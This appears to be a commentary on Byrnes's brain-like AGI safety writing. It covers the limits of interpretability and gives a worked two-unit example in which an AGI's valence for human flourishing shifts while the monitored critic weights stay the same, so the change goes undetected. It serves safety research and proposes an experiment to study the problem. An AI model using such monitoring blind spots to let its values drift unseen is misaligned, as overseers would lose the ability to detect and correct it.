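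Byrnes argues that results from language models do not carry over to brain-like AGI in general. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he attributes language models' abilities overwhelmingly to imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn its goals from a reward function. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a brain-like AGI would describe its motives in familiar human terms.

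He also gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent. Some of what an AGI learns may be impossible to put into words, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson. If understanding one concept takes careful work, understanding millions may not be feasible. The AGI would keep learning, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to repeat the analysis. And a company that kept pausing its AGI could lose out to a less careful competitor.

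The two-unit network shows why continued learning is a problem even for a correct analysis. Suppose the programmers have set the weights to (4, −1.25), so that talk about human flourishing has a valence of only 1.4. The AGI then learns more, and its pattern for that concept shifts from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The valence rises to 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 1.25 = 2.45, but the critic's weights stay the same, so someone who monitored only those weights would miss the change.

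Researchers could study this problem now in a small reinforcement learning agent with a separate linear critic. They could give a few concepts known valences, let the agent keep learning, and have a second team that hasn't been told the valences estimate them at intervals. If the estimates became less accurate as the agent learned, the rate of decline would indicate how often a larger system would need to be checked.
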